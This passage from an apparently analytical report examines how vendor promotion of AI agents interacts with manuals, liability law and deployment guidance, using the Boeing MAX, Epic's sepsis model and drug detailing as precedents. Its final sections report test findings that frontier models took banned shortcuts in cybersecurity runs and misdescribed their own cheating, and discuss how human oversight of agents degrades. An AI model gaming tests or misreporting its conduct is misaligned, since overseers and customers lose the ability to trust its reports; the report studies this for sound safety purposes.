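The airlines also had their own reasons to skip simulator training. The Daily Herald reports that they had been demanding an aircraft their pilots could fly without it. Simulators were also scarce. In January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 pilots who flew 737s. If each pilot had trained alone for three hours, with the simulator running 20 hours a day, American would have needed 630 days to train them all. An airline could have decided to skip the training because of cost alone, especially once the FAA had ruled it unnecessary.

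Missing information probably mattered most. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot struggled in a simulator to respond to a false MCAS activation and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this result with the FAA, airlines or MAX pilots, so Lion Air's managers could not take it into account, however sceptical they were. Even if Lion Air had insisted on three hours in a simulator, its instructors might not have known to practise an MCAS failure.

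The two executives who had led the MAX programme told the House committee that their aim was safety, because a pilot who flies an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon is less likely to make a mistake if the two handle alike. That is a good reason to make the aircraft similar, but it does little to justify skipping practice on the part that differed.

In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The House committee's majority staff wrote its report, according to *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The report therefore lacks the neutrality of a court finding, but it relies heavily on Boeing's own documents. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge.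 A federal jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing at the government's request. These cases concerned what Boeing told the FAA, so they did not settle how much Boeing's sales message influenced the airlines.

### How advice about the autopilot became airline policy

Airlines base much of their operating procedures on the manufacturer's manuals, so a manufacturer's advice about when to use automation can become an airline's rule. For example, one of the "golden rules" Airbus teaches pilots is to use the appropriate level of automation at all times. Airlines add their own automation policies to such advice, and some encouraged pilots to use as much automation as they could.

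In January 2013, however, the FAA issued a safety alert urging airlines to promote manual flying when conditions were suitable, because an analysis of flight data had found more errors when pilots flew by hand. Although airlines are heavily regulated and record their flights in detail, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often their pilots flew manually. The FAA published fuller guidance on manual flying in November 2022.

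None of this shows that the manufacturers' advice was bad. Deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures that the Senate Commerce Committee cites. Automation probably contributed to that fall, so relying on it more may have been the right choice on most flights, even if pilots lost some of the skill they needed when it failed.

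### An alarm that came with the software

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

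In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. In 183 of the cases it caught, doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, so even this weak model could have helped some patients.

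Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said it used a different definition. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a doctor intervened. A model can do well on that test by spotting patients whom doctors are already starting to treat. Epic's figure therefore didn't show whether the alarm would go off before doctors noticed, which is what a hospital wants to know.

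Some hospitals' results differed from Michigan's. Scores in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some hospitals may well have got the performance Epic advertised. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

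In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 patient visits at four health systems.

| Version | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan in 2018–19; 0.65–0.84 at the four systems |
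| Second (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at the four systems |

This time the results supported Epic's figures, but false alarms remained a problem. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. Hospitals also needed different alarm settings to catch the same share of cases. To catch 60%, Michigan had to set its alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. Although both used the same product, Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting.

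More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it and been satisfied, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

It is hard to say how much Epic's accuracy figures influenced these hospitals. Clinical guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for sepsis, and the federal government judges hospitals partly on their sepsis rates, so the hospitals wanted some kind of alarm. Epic's worked inside software they already had, and a hospital could have switched it on without anyone reading the information sheet. The 2021 study also does not show that doctors trusted the alarm too much. When an alarm is wrong seven times out of eight, people are at least as likely to learn to ignore it as to trust it too much.

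### Which hospitals check for themselves

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues used a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 American hospitals to study how many test their predictive models. Of the hospitals that used such models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

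These figures include only hospitals that checked most or all of their models, as *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* makes clear. The results are more reassuring if hospitals that checked only some are counted too. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a government analysis by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), found that 80% had checked at least a few models for accuracy in 2023 and 82% in 2024. The share that had checked all or most rose from 63% to 71%.

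Another 15% of hospitals in 2024 said they didn't know, which leaves only about 3% that said they had not checked. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model, the doctors who receive its alerts probably don't know either. The hospitals also reported on themselves, and a "check" could be anything from a careful study to a few hours of work in a spreadsheet.

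Nong and colleagues found that hospitals tested more often if they built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger system. Hospitals were less likely to report testing if they used models for billing or outpatient follow-up than if they used them to predict risks for inpatients. The researchers thought people might mistakenly see administrative uses as low-risk. A finance department could make the same mistake with an invoice agent. The researchers also suggested that some hospitals skip testing because it costs money, they lack the skills or they think nobody requires it (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

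A hospital's choice of records software supplier predicts its use of AI better than its ability to test AI does. In 2024, 90% of hospitals that used software from Epic, the market leader, had predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that in 2025 Epic's customers were still about 20 percentage points more likely to use predictive or generative AI, after allowing for differences such as size and wealth. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* found that hospitals that had tested their predictive models less thoroughly were more likely to be early users of generative AI.

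Epic could have this apparent influence without persuading anyone, because a tool built into the records system is easier to switch on than one from another company. The market leader's customers were also more likely than other hospitals to test their models, so customers who readily adopt a vendor's AI don't always accept it uncritically.

### What happened when hospitals limited sales visits

Drug companies send representatives to doctors' offices to promote medicines, a practice called detailing. Between 2006 and 2012, some American academic medical centres restricted these visits, which allowed researchers to study what happens when professionals hear less from a vendor. Nobody has yet studied this for AI agents.

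*Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 centres that adopted restrictions on drug companies' sales representatives with 24,593 similar doctors who faced none. It used 16 million prescriptions in eight classes of drugs, such as antidepressants and sleep aids, to calculate each drug's share of a doctor's prescriptions in its class before and after the policy began.

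They then subtracted the change among the comparison doctors. For example, if a promoted drug's share had fallen three points at the 19 centres and one point elsewhere, they would have linked a two-point fall to the policy. This method removes trends that affect both groups, such as a cheaper rival drug reaching the market.

Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The policies were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, or about 9% of that share. Drugs that companies were not promoting in person gained 0.84 percentage points.

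The effect was statistically significant in six of the eight drug classes and at nine of the 19 centres. It was significant at eight of the 11 centres that had restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and set up a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the other eight. This suggests that weak policies achieve little, although a small centre could have had the same effect as a large one and still missed statistical significance.

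Larkin and colleagues did not assign the policies at random. A centre that restricts sales visits may also start teaching its doctors about conflicts of interest or encouraging cheaper drugs in the same year, and the measured effect of the policy would then include the effects of those changes. The policies also covered more than messages. Representatives often bring meals, gifts and free samples, so part of the effect may come from doctors returning a favour or having samples on hand.

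Other research mostly supports this. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a review of ten studies, found that doctors with more exposure to industry payments or marketing tended to prescribe more, and that restrictions significantly reduced prescribing mainly when they were comprehensive. Policies also depend on people knowing about them. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical investigators interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their own institution's rules.

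Prescribing promoted drugs less often is not always an improvement. Some doctors rely on drug company representatives to learn about new medicines, and places that restrict their visits adopt new medicines more slowly, according to *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*. Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns* quotes an editorial that raised a similar concern about removing this education without replacing it. Larkin and colleagues measured which drugs doctors chose but did not measure whether their patients did better.

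The 9% should not be applied directly to AI agents. Doctors don't pay for the drugs they prescribe, so they have less reason to resist a sales pitch than a firm that loses money when its agent makes mistakes. But doctors at the 19 centres could still see advertisements and attend sponsored conferences, so the restrictions removed only part of the marketing. The study also concerns which product doctors chose, and a firm could choose an agent because of its marketing and still check the agent's work carefully.

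### What protected the customers who resisted?

Customers benefited from having information the vendor didn't control. Michigan could challenge Epic's figures because it had the records of thousands of patients and could find out which of them had developed sepsis. No airline could have done the same with MCAS, because the failure was too rare to show up in ordinary flying and Boeing had the relevant test results.

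Authority also helped customers resist persuasion. If a hospital kept representatives out of the building and enforced the rule, they could not talk an individual doctor into an exception. Lion Air's managers had only their own judgement to set against the manufacturer's, and the FAA had already accepted less training. Even expertise and authority together were not enough when the vendor withheld facts. The FAA's own specialists had the power to require simulator training and had argued for it, but they gave way without knowing about the redesign of MCAS, which the manufacturer had not disclosed to them.

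Small customers are at a disadvantage because testing takes money and skill. The kitchen-fittings firm is more like a rural hospital than Michigan. It has no one whose job is to test software, and it probably wouldn't publish the results of any tests it did run. Cloud companies eventually helped such customers by changing their default settings, but a firm can't learn from default settings how accurate an agent is on its own invoices.

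A firm can test an agent that pays invoices more easily than an airline can test an aircraft, because agents make mistakes often enough to count and the firm already knows whom it should have paid last year. The firm could run the agent on 500 old invoices without letting it send any money. The finance manager should find about ten errors if the agent is 98% accurate, and about 25 if it is 95% accurate. She would have to hide the record of what the firm paid, or the agent could copy the answers. Epic's first model had a similar flaw, because it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, and doctors often order antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis.

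## Who is liable when promotion and warnings disagree?

Suppose a vendor writes on its launch page that an agent can do a whole job alone, but recommends in the manual that a person approve every deletion. Sooner or later, a customer who follows the launch page will lose data and blame that page, and the vendor will point to the manual in response.

American and European law both give promotion some weight, and heavy promotion can sometimes negate an otherwise adequate warning. But this mostly helps people who suffer physical harm, or regulators who pursue a seller over a false claim. A business that loses money because it supervised an agent too loosely will usually have to rely on its contract, which the vendor probably wrote.

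### When is a claim about AI deceptive?

In the United States, section 5(a) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC, which enforces the Act, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone. Its long-standing policy is that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline, though it judges an advertisement aimed at specialists by what specialists would understand.

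A recent case closely resembles the kitchen-fittings firm's problem. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was more than 98% accurate, according to the Federal Register (2025). Independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC reaches settlement over generative AI detection claims*. The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool had been trained or tuned to classify only academic writing, although Workado claimed to have used a much wider range of material. Under the final order, Workado can't make claims about how well such a product works unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them.

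The invoice agent's vendor also advertised 98%. If it measured that figure only on customers with tidy paperwork and didn't tell other buyers, it would be doing roughly what the FTC accused Workado of.

The FTC's consumer protection work also covers small businesses. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which had marketed its "conversational AI" as able to replace human customer service staff, according to CFO Dive. Many of the alleged victims were small-business owners, and the FTC (2025) put individual losses at up to $250,000. The complaint, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), alleged that customers had to write an answer to every possible question before the product would work. But the case also concerned promises about earnings and refunds, so it was only partly about what AI can do unsupervised.

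Air AI's March 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators could not pay it, and the operators will hand over $50,000, CFO Dive reported. Customers can't sue under section 5 themselves. An FTC case may stop a misleading claim, but it may not recover the money a firm has already lost.

Much of what frontier developers write about delegation would be hard to challenge as deceptive. Nobody can measure whether an agent is a "coworker", and American courts often excuse vague praise of a product as puffery. OpenAI's statement that Presence resolves 75% of inbound issues without human assistance is easier to check, as is a promise that guardrails will stop destructive actions. The founder of PocketOS says he relied on that kind of promise about guardrails.

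### What the FTC wants from Anthropic and OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency is looking into possible consumer protection violations. The demands are each more than 50 pages long and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's reporting, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

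With both sets of documents, the FTC could compare what the companies advertised about safety with what they knew. That would be a new kind of case, because the earlier ones, against Workado and Air AI, involved small companies whose products allegedly did not work. But a demand for documents is not an accusation, and the reported requests do not specifically concern how closely customers should supervise agents.

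### The antibiotic that doctors knew was dangerous

The idea that promotion can undo a warning comes from lawsuits over Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that the drug company Parke, Davis began selling in 1949. Medical journals soon linked it to aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow that can kill. In 1952 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered a warning on the label. Parke, Davis complied and wrote to 200,000 doctors about the risk, according to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Love v. Wolf*, one of those lawsuits.

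The company also kept promoting the drug heavily. The California Supreme Court's *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co* (1973) describes letters to salesmen that appeared to minimise the danger, and sales visits at which nobody mentioned it aloud. Parke, Davis gave away calendars and rulers that carried the drug's name but no warning. It left the danger out of its entry in the 1962 edition of a drug encyclopedia that doctors widely used.

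In 1964 Dr A. J. Beland prescribed Chloromycetin to Phyllis Stevens after operating on her for a lung condition. Her bone marrow failed and she died the following year. A jury awarded her family $400,000 against both Beland and Parke, Davis.

Parke, Davis argued that it had warned doctors, and Beland, the prescribing doctor, testified that he had known about the danger. The California Supreme Court still unanimously upheld the verdict. It held that an adequate warning may be "eroded or even nullified by overpromotion" if a vigorous sales campaign persuades the doctor to disregard it. Beland's negligence did not relieve the company of liability, because the jury could reasonably find that his prescription was a foreseeable consequence of the campaign.

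Beland remained liable too. If courts applied the same idea to AI agents, a business that ignored the manual because of the advertising would share responsibility with the vendor.

By a researcher's standards, the evidence that the campaign had influenced Beland was thin. He could not remember getting any specific information directly from the company. The court let the jury infer the influence from the salesmen's visits, the advertisements in journals he read, and another doctor's opinion that promotion had "played a role" in unsound prescribing. The later study of academic medical centres could estimate the effect of limiting sales visits across thousands of doctors, but not whether a visit had caused any one prescription. Anyone who sued an AI vendor over a single loosened approval rule would also find it hard to show that the vendor's messages had caused the change.

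### Would the argument work for business software?

It probably wouldn't in an ordinary dispute between a vendor and its customer. The California Supreme Court was applying a rule about "physical harm", while most losses from business software are financial. When a faulty product costs a business money and does no other damage, American courts generally won't let the business sue in tort, the part of the law that covers injuries outside a contract. The business has to rely on its contract, in which AI developers cap and exclude their liability.

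Fraud is a partial exception, but the customer would normally have to prove that the vendor knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that it was reasonable to believe it. A vendor would argue that nobody could reasonably rely on a slogan after receiving a manual that contradicted it.

A negotiated contract weakens the customer's position further. A bank whose lawyers spent two months on the terms could have asked the vendor to include the launch page's promises. Many business contracts also state that nothing outside the document counts as a promise. The kitchen-fittings firm is more sympathetic because it clicked "accept" without negotiating, but American courts usually enforce standard terms between businesses.

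The overpromotion argument is more promising when the injured person isn't the vendor's customer. Phyllis Stevens did not buy Chloromycetin from Parke, Davis under negotiated terms, and her doctor stood between her and the company much as a deployer stands between an AI vendor and the public. Suppose a vendor advertises an agent that runs warehouse machinery unattended, the manual warns against leaving it unattended, and the machinery crushes a visitor's hand. The visitor's lawyer could make nearly the same argument as the Stevens family. Whether a court would extend the doctrine from drugs to software is unsettled.

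### The EU's rules for manuals and supervisors

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" (RGPD's *Article 13*). Providers are the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own names. The instructions must cover the system's capabilities, limitations and level of accuracy (European Commission's *Article 13*).

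Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. That includes helping those people stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers duties of their own. They must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if they have reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk.

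A deployer who follows a high-risk system's launch page and ignores its instructions would therefore break the law. Promotion can still affect whether these duties apply, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional and sales material. A vendor that advertises an agent for screening job applicants could not easily avoid the high-risk rules by describing a more modest purpose in the manual.

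But the small print can also help the original developer. If a customer turns a general-purpose agent into a high-risk system, the customer takes on the provider's duties, and the original developer normally has to cooperate and share information. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, that obligation does not apply if the developer expressly specified that nobody may convert the system to high-risk use.

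Most of the agents discussed here fall outside these articles. The high-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review), but not paying suppliers. The duties also don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

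The same amendment weakened a duty that applies to every deployer. Businesses used to have to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding, a requirement that is easier to meet with a short training video.

### A liability law that discounts warnings

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but doesn't compensate anyone who suffers a loss. For compensation, the EU has a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*). It covers products that reach the market after that date.

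The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It treats software as a product, including AI that customers use through the cloud. Manufacturers can't exclude or cap this liability by contract.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the manufacturer presented it. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Courts must also allow for foreseeable carelessness, such as a machine operator's loss of concentration. Approving an agent's fiftieth request without reading it might also count, but no court has had the chance to decide that under the new rules.

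Of these laws, the directive comes closest to holding a vendor to the claims on its launch page, but it protects only individual people. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally, but not for purely financial loss. The kitchen-fittings firm could not use the directive to recover a duplicate payment of $30,000 or the cost of a deleted sales database.

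However, the firm could become a defendant. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. If the firm's own-brand kitchen-planning agent switched on a customer's oven and started a fire, the injured customer could sue both the firm and the company that built the agent.

The directive may apply unevenly at first. Five days before the deadline for implementing it, the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until a country passes an implementing law, people there generally can't rely on a directive in a lawsuit against a private company. It is also unclear when a cloud agent that changes every week counts as a new product, though an update that substantially modifies the agent would make it one.

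A second proposal, the AI liability directive, would have been more useful to businesses because it would have made it easier for victims, including companies, to prove that somebody's fault had caused their loss. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

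### Who pays for the deleted client records?

A tax adviser with twelve employees keeps records for 400 clients, most of them households. A vendor advertises an agent that tidies client files overnight without supervision. In the manual, the vendor recommends a separate backup and human approval for deletions, but the approval setting is off by default. Nobody at the firm reads the manual. One night the agent mistakes the clients' records for duplicates and deletes them all. The firm spends $60,000 rebuilding the records, and some clients miss a filing deadline and pay a total of $10,000 in penalties.

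| Claim | Likely result | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Clients against the tax firm | Strong | How much each client can recover |
| Tax firm against the vendor, under the contract | Weak | Whether a court would enforce the liability cap |
| Tax firm against the vendor, for a misleading launch page | Depends on the wording | Whether the manual corrects the launch page |
| Clients against the vendor in the US, for overpromotion | Weak | Whether the doctrine covers software, or losses of data and money |
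| Household clients against the vendor under the EU directive | Uncertain | Whether the records count as professional data |
| FTC against the vendor | Possible if the claim was deceptive | Whether "without supervision" is a factual claim |

The clients' claim against their adviser is the most straightforward. The firm was supposed to look after their records, and ignoring the manual is good evidence that it was careless. It could not defend itself by pointing to an advertisement the clients had never seen. In the EU, the clients might also have a claim under data protection law, which covers the accidental destruction of personal data.

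The firm would then try to recover the money from the vendor. If it pays $500 a month and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, it could get at most $6,000 of its $70,000. Even that is doubtful, because nobody switched approvals on, so the agent worked as documented when it deleted files without approval. The firm's best argument might be that the vendor chose a dangerous default, but the contract probably contains no promise about defaults.

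The firm would have a much better case for misrepresentation if the launch page had said that the agent never deletes a client's only copy, because that statement would be specific and false. The vendor would reply that the manual corrected it. A court would then have to decide whether a twelve-person firm should have read the manual, and the answer could vary by state.

If a different company developed the model inside the agent, claims against that developer would be even weaker, because the tax firm may have no contract with it and may never have seen its promotion. In the EU, the developer could share liability for a defective component, but only for the kinds of damage that the directive covers.

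Under the directive, the tax firm can't claim, but a family might. The firm's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the vendor owes the family, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less when someone else is also at fault. However, the directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes, and a family's tax records are private to the family but also part of the firm's working files. If a court treated them as the firm's, the family would get nothing from the vendor. Otherwise, the family might recover its late-filing penalty as well, because the directive covers financial losses that follow from the destruction of protected data.

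The vendor's position would be much worse if somebody had been hurt. Suppose the customer was a home-care company in the EU, and the agent deleted a patient's allergy record, and as a result a nurse gave the patient the wrong drug. The patient could sue the vendor without proving that the vendor was careless, and the vendor could not defeat the claim just by pointing to the manual or the liability cap.

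## What should a developer's deployment guidance contain?

The tax firm's vendor gave good advice about backups and approvals in its manual, but nobody at the firm read it, and approvals were off by default. Courts can decide who pays for such a loss, but better deployment guidance might prevent it by covering what the agent gets wrong, which mistakes a reviewer is likely to miss, and which actions the agent should never take alone.

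Public bodies have started to publish advice on AI agents. They give developers a long list of features to build, but much less guidance on what to tell customers.

### What public bodies ask of developers

The most detailed requests to developers are in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote. The agencies label the design practices as mainly for developers, the development practices as mainly for developers and vendors, and the practices for deployment and daily operation as mainly for vendors and operators.

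The agencies want developers to build in points where a person can watch, interrupt, approve or reverse an agent's work. Each agent should have its own identity and keep logs by default, and customers should be able to go back to an earlier version. Developers should also test agents at several levels of autonomy. The agencies encourage researchers and security staff to share test results across the field, but they don't ask developers to give customers an error rate.

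The agencies expect operators to limit access, increase autonomy in stages and decide who is responsible for errors. They also tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of automating it. Taken literally, this advice would probably rule out the invoice agent. It is much more cautious than OpenAI's description of dots as agents "built to handle everything".

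Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) addresses its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) mainly to the customer. Under the framework, the organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does. IMDA tells deployers to consider contract terms on security and performance guarantees, and to check whether the product has controls such as restricted access keys and logs. If the vendor offers too little, the deployer should reconsider the project, look for another product or give the agent a smaller job.

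A bank can negotiate on those points, but the kitchen-fittings firm clicked "accept", and no vendor is likely to write it a performance guarantee. In May, IMDA updated the framework to separate the responsibilities of platform providers from those of companies that build systems or apps, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). This separation could at least help a customer work out whom to ask. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on AI in cyber defence (2026) also relies on the buyer to ask, and lists questions to put to vendors.

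The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative in February to develop standards and guidance for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes a NIST concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, and NIST's plans to hold listening sessions for finance, health care and education. At the time, NIST was still collecting evidence about what makes agents hard to deploy.

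### One page for the invoice agent

None of this gives the finance manager what she needs to decide how many payments to read. The table uses invented figures to show what the invoice agent's vendor could publish for her.

| Item | What the vendor might write |
|---|---|
| Suitable uses | Paying listed suppliers when the order and delivery note match |
| Unsuitable uses | Changing bank details, paying staff, settling disputed invoices |
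| Failures | With this model and version, 19 wrong payments per 1,000 invoices at 12 firms (lowest 6, highest 41) |
| Human reviewers | Caught 55% of wrong payments in the first 20 minutes and 30% after an hour |
| Prior approval | The first payment to any account, and any payment above a limit the firm chooses |
| Access | Can read orders and prepare payments, but cannot edit supplier records |
| Accountable person | The firm enters a name before the agent can pay anyone |
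| Changes | 30 days' notice to that person before any default becomes looser |
| Incidents | A list every three months, with the number of payments made in that time |
| Promotion | Advertisements that mention unsupervised work also give the failure figures |

### Suitable jobs and failure rates

Developers' usage policies restrict some uses, but mainly to protect people outside the business. Customers also need to know where an agent is likely to cost them money. IMDA's criteria are a reasonable way to sort jobs by risk: how much error is acceptable, whether the agent can change records or only read them, whether changes are easy to reverse, and how freely the agent chooses its own steps. By these criteria, an agent that summarises meetings would be low-risk, unlike one that pays new suppliers.

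Naming specific weaknesses seems to help. In Singer and Jenness's driving experiment, people whose training emphasized the car's limits were almost twice as likely to know afterwards that it didn't respond to vehicles beside it. A vendor could write that its invoice agent doesn't detect when a supplier's bank details have changed, which would be more useful than advice to "review important payments".

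Guidance that gives a failure rate should also state the task, the kind of customer and what counted as a failure. Epic's accuracy figure for its first sepsis alarm was defensible under Epic's own definition, but Michigan measured much lower accuracy on its own patients. The range in the invoice table therefore matters more than the average. A firm with untidy paperwork should plan for 41 wrong payments per 1,000, at least until it has counted its own wrong payments.

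### Why the guidance has to name the model

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for cheating, which it defines as taking a banned or out-of-scope shortcut to a goal. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat. Over 475 cybersecurity test runs each, the rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

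At those rates, GPT-5.4 would cheat in 141 of 1,000 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. The tests measured hacking ability, so the rates could be quite different in office work. A vendor that quotes a cheating rate should therefore say which test produced it.

Customers can't tell from an agent's brand name how it will behave, because a software company can switch its "AI accounts-payable specialist" from one model to another without changing anything the customer sees. Suppose the old model broke the rules in 1% of test runs and the new one in 50%. A customer who relied on guidance written for the old model would give the new one far too much freedom.

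A customer also can't assume that a more capable model cheats less. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute found training methods substantially shape this behaviour.

How often a model breaks the rules in tests can help a customer decide how far to rely on written instructions. If it does so in half of its test runs, the customer should enforce every important limit through permissions. These rates don't predict how many invoices will go wrong, because an agent that never breaks the rules can still misread a delivery note.

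Guidance should also tell customers not to rely on an agent's account of its conduct. When the AI Security Institute asked models about their attempts to cheat, fewer than half of the models' answers described the attempts as wrong, possibly because some models had misunderstood what the rules allowed.

### How well do reviewers catch the failures, and for how long?

The harm a customer should expect depends on how often the agent fails and how many of those failures are stopped. Developers rarely publish anything about how many are stopped, but Anthropic did for Claude Code. Paid testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and an automated check blocked 89%.

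Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such results will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that as automation does more, operators get less practice and are then least prepared when it fails. Someone who supervises an agent has to do her own task while judging the agent's steps, which come faster than she can read them. She starts to take shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it is well written. If a developer then trains new models on approvals like hers, the models may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve quickly, and the next reviewer will find it even harder to spot a problem.

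There is good evidence that people supervise automation badly. The claim that using AI erodes their skills over time relies more on early findings, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The training loop is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. That difference is real, but people may still learn. Experienced Claude Code users did change how they supervised, but nobody has measured whether this helped them catch more mistakes.

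The practical proposals are worth trying even if the lasting loss of skill turns out to be small. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build interfaces that make people think at the right moments. A reviewer might record her own decision before she sees the agent's, or say what evidence would change her mind. The agent could also present related actions together, and software could handle the checks that need no judgement.

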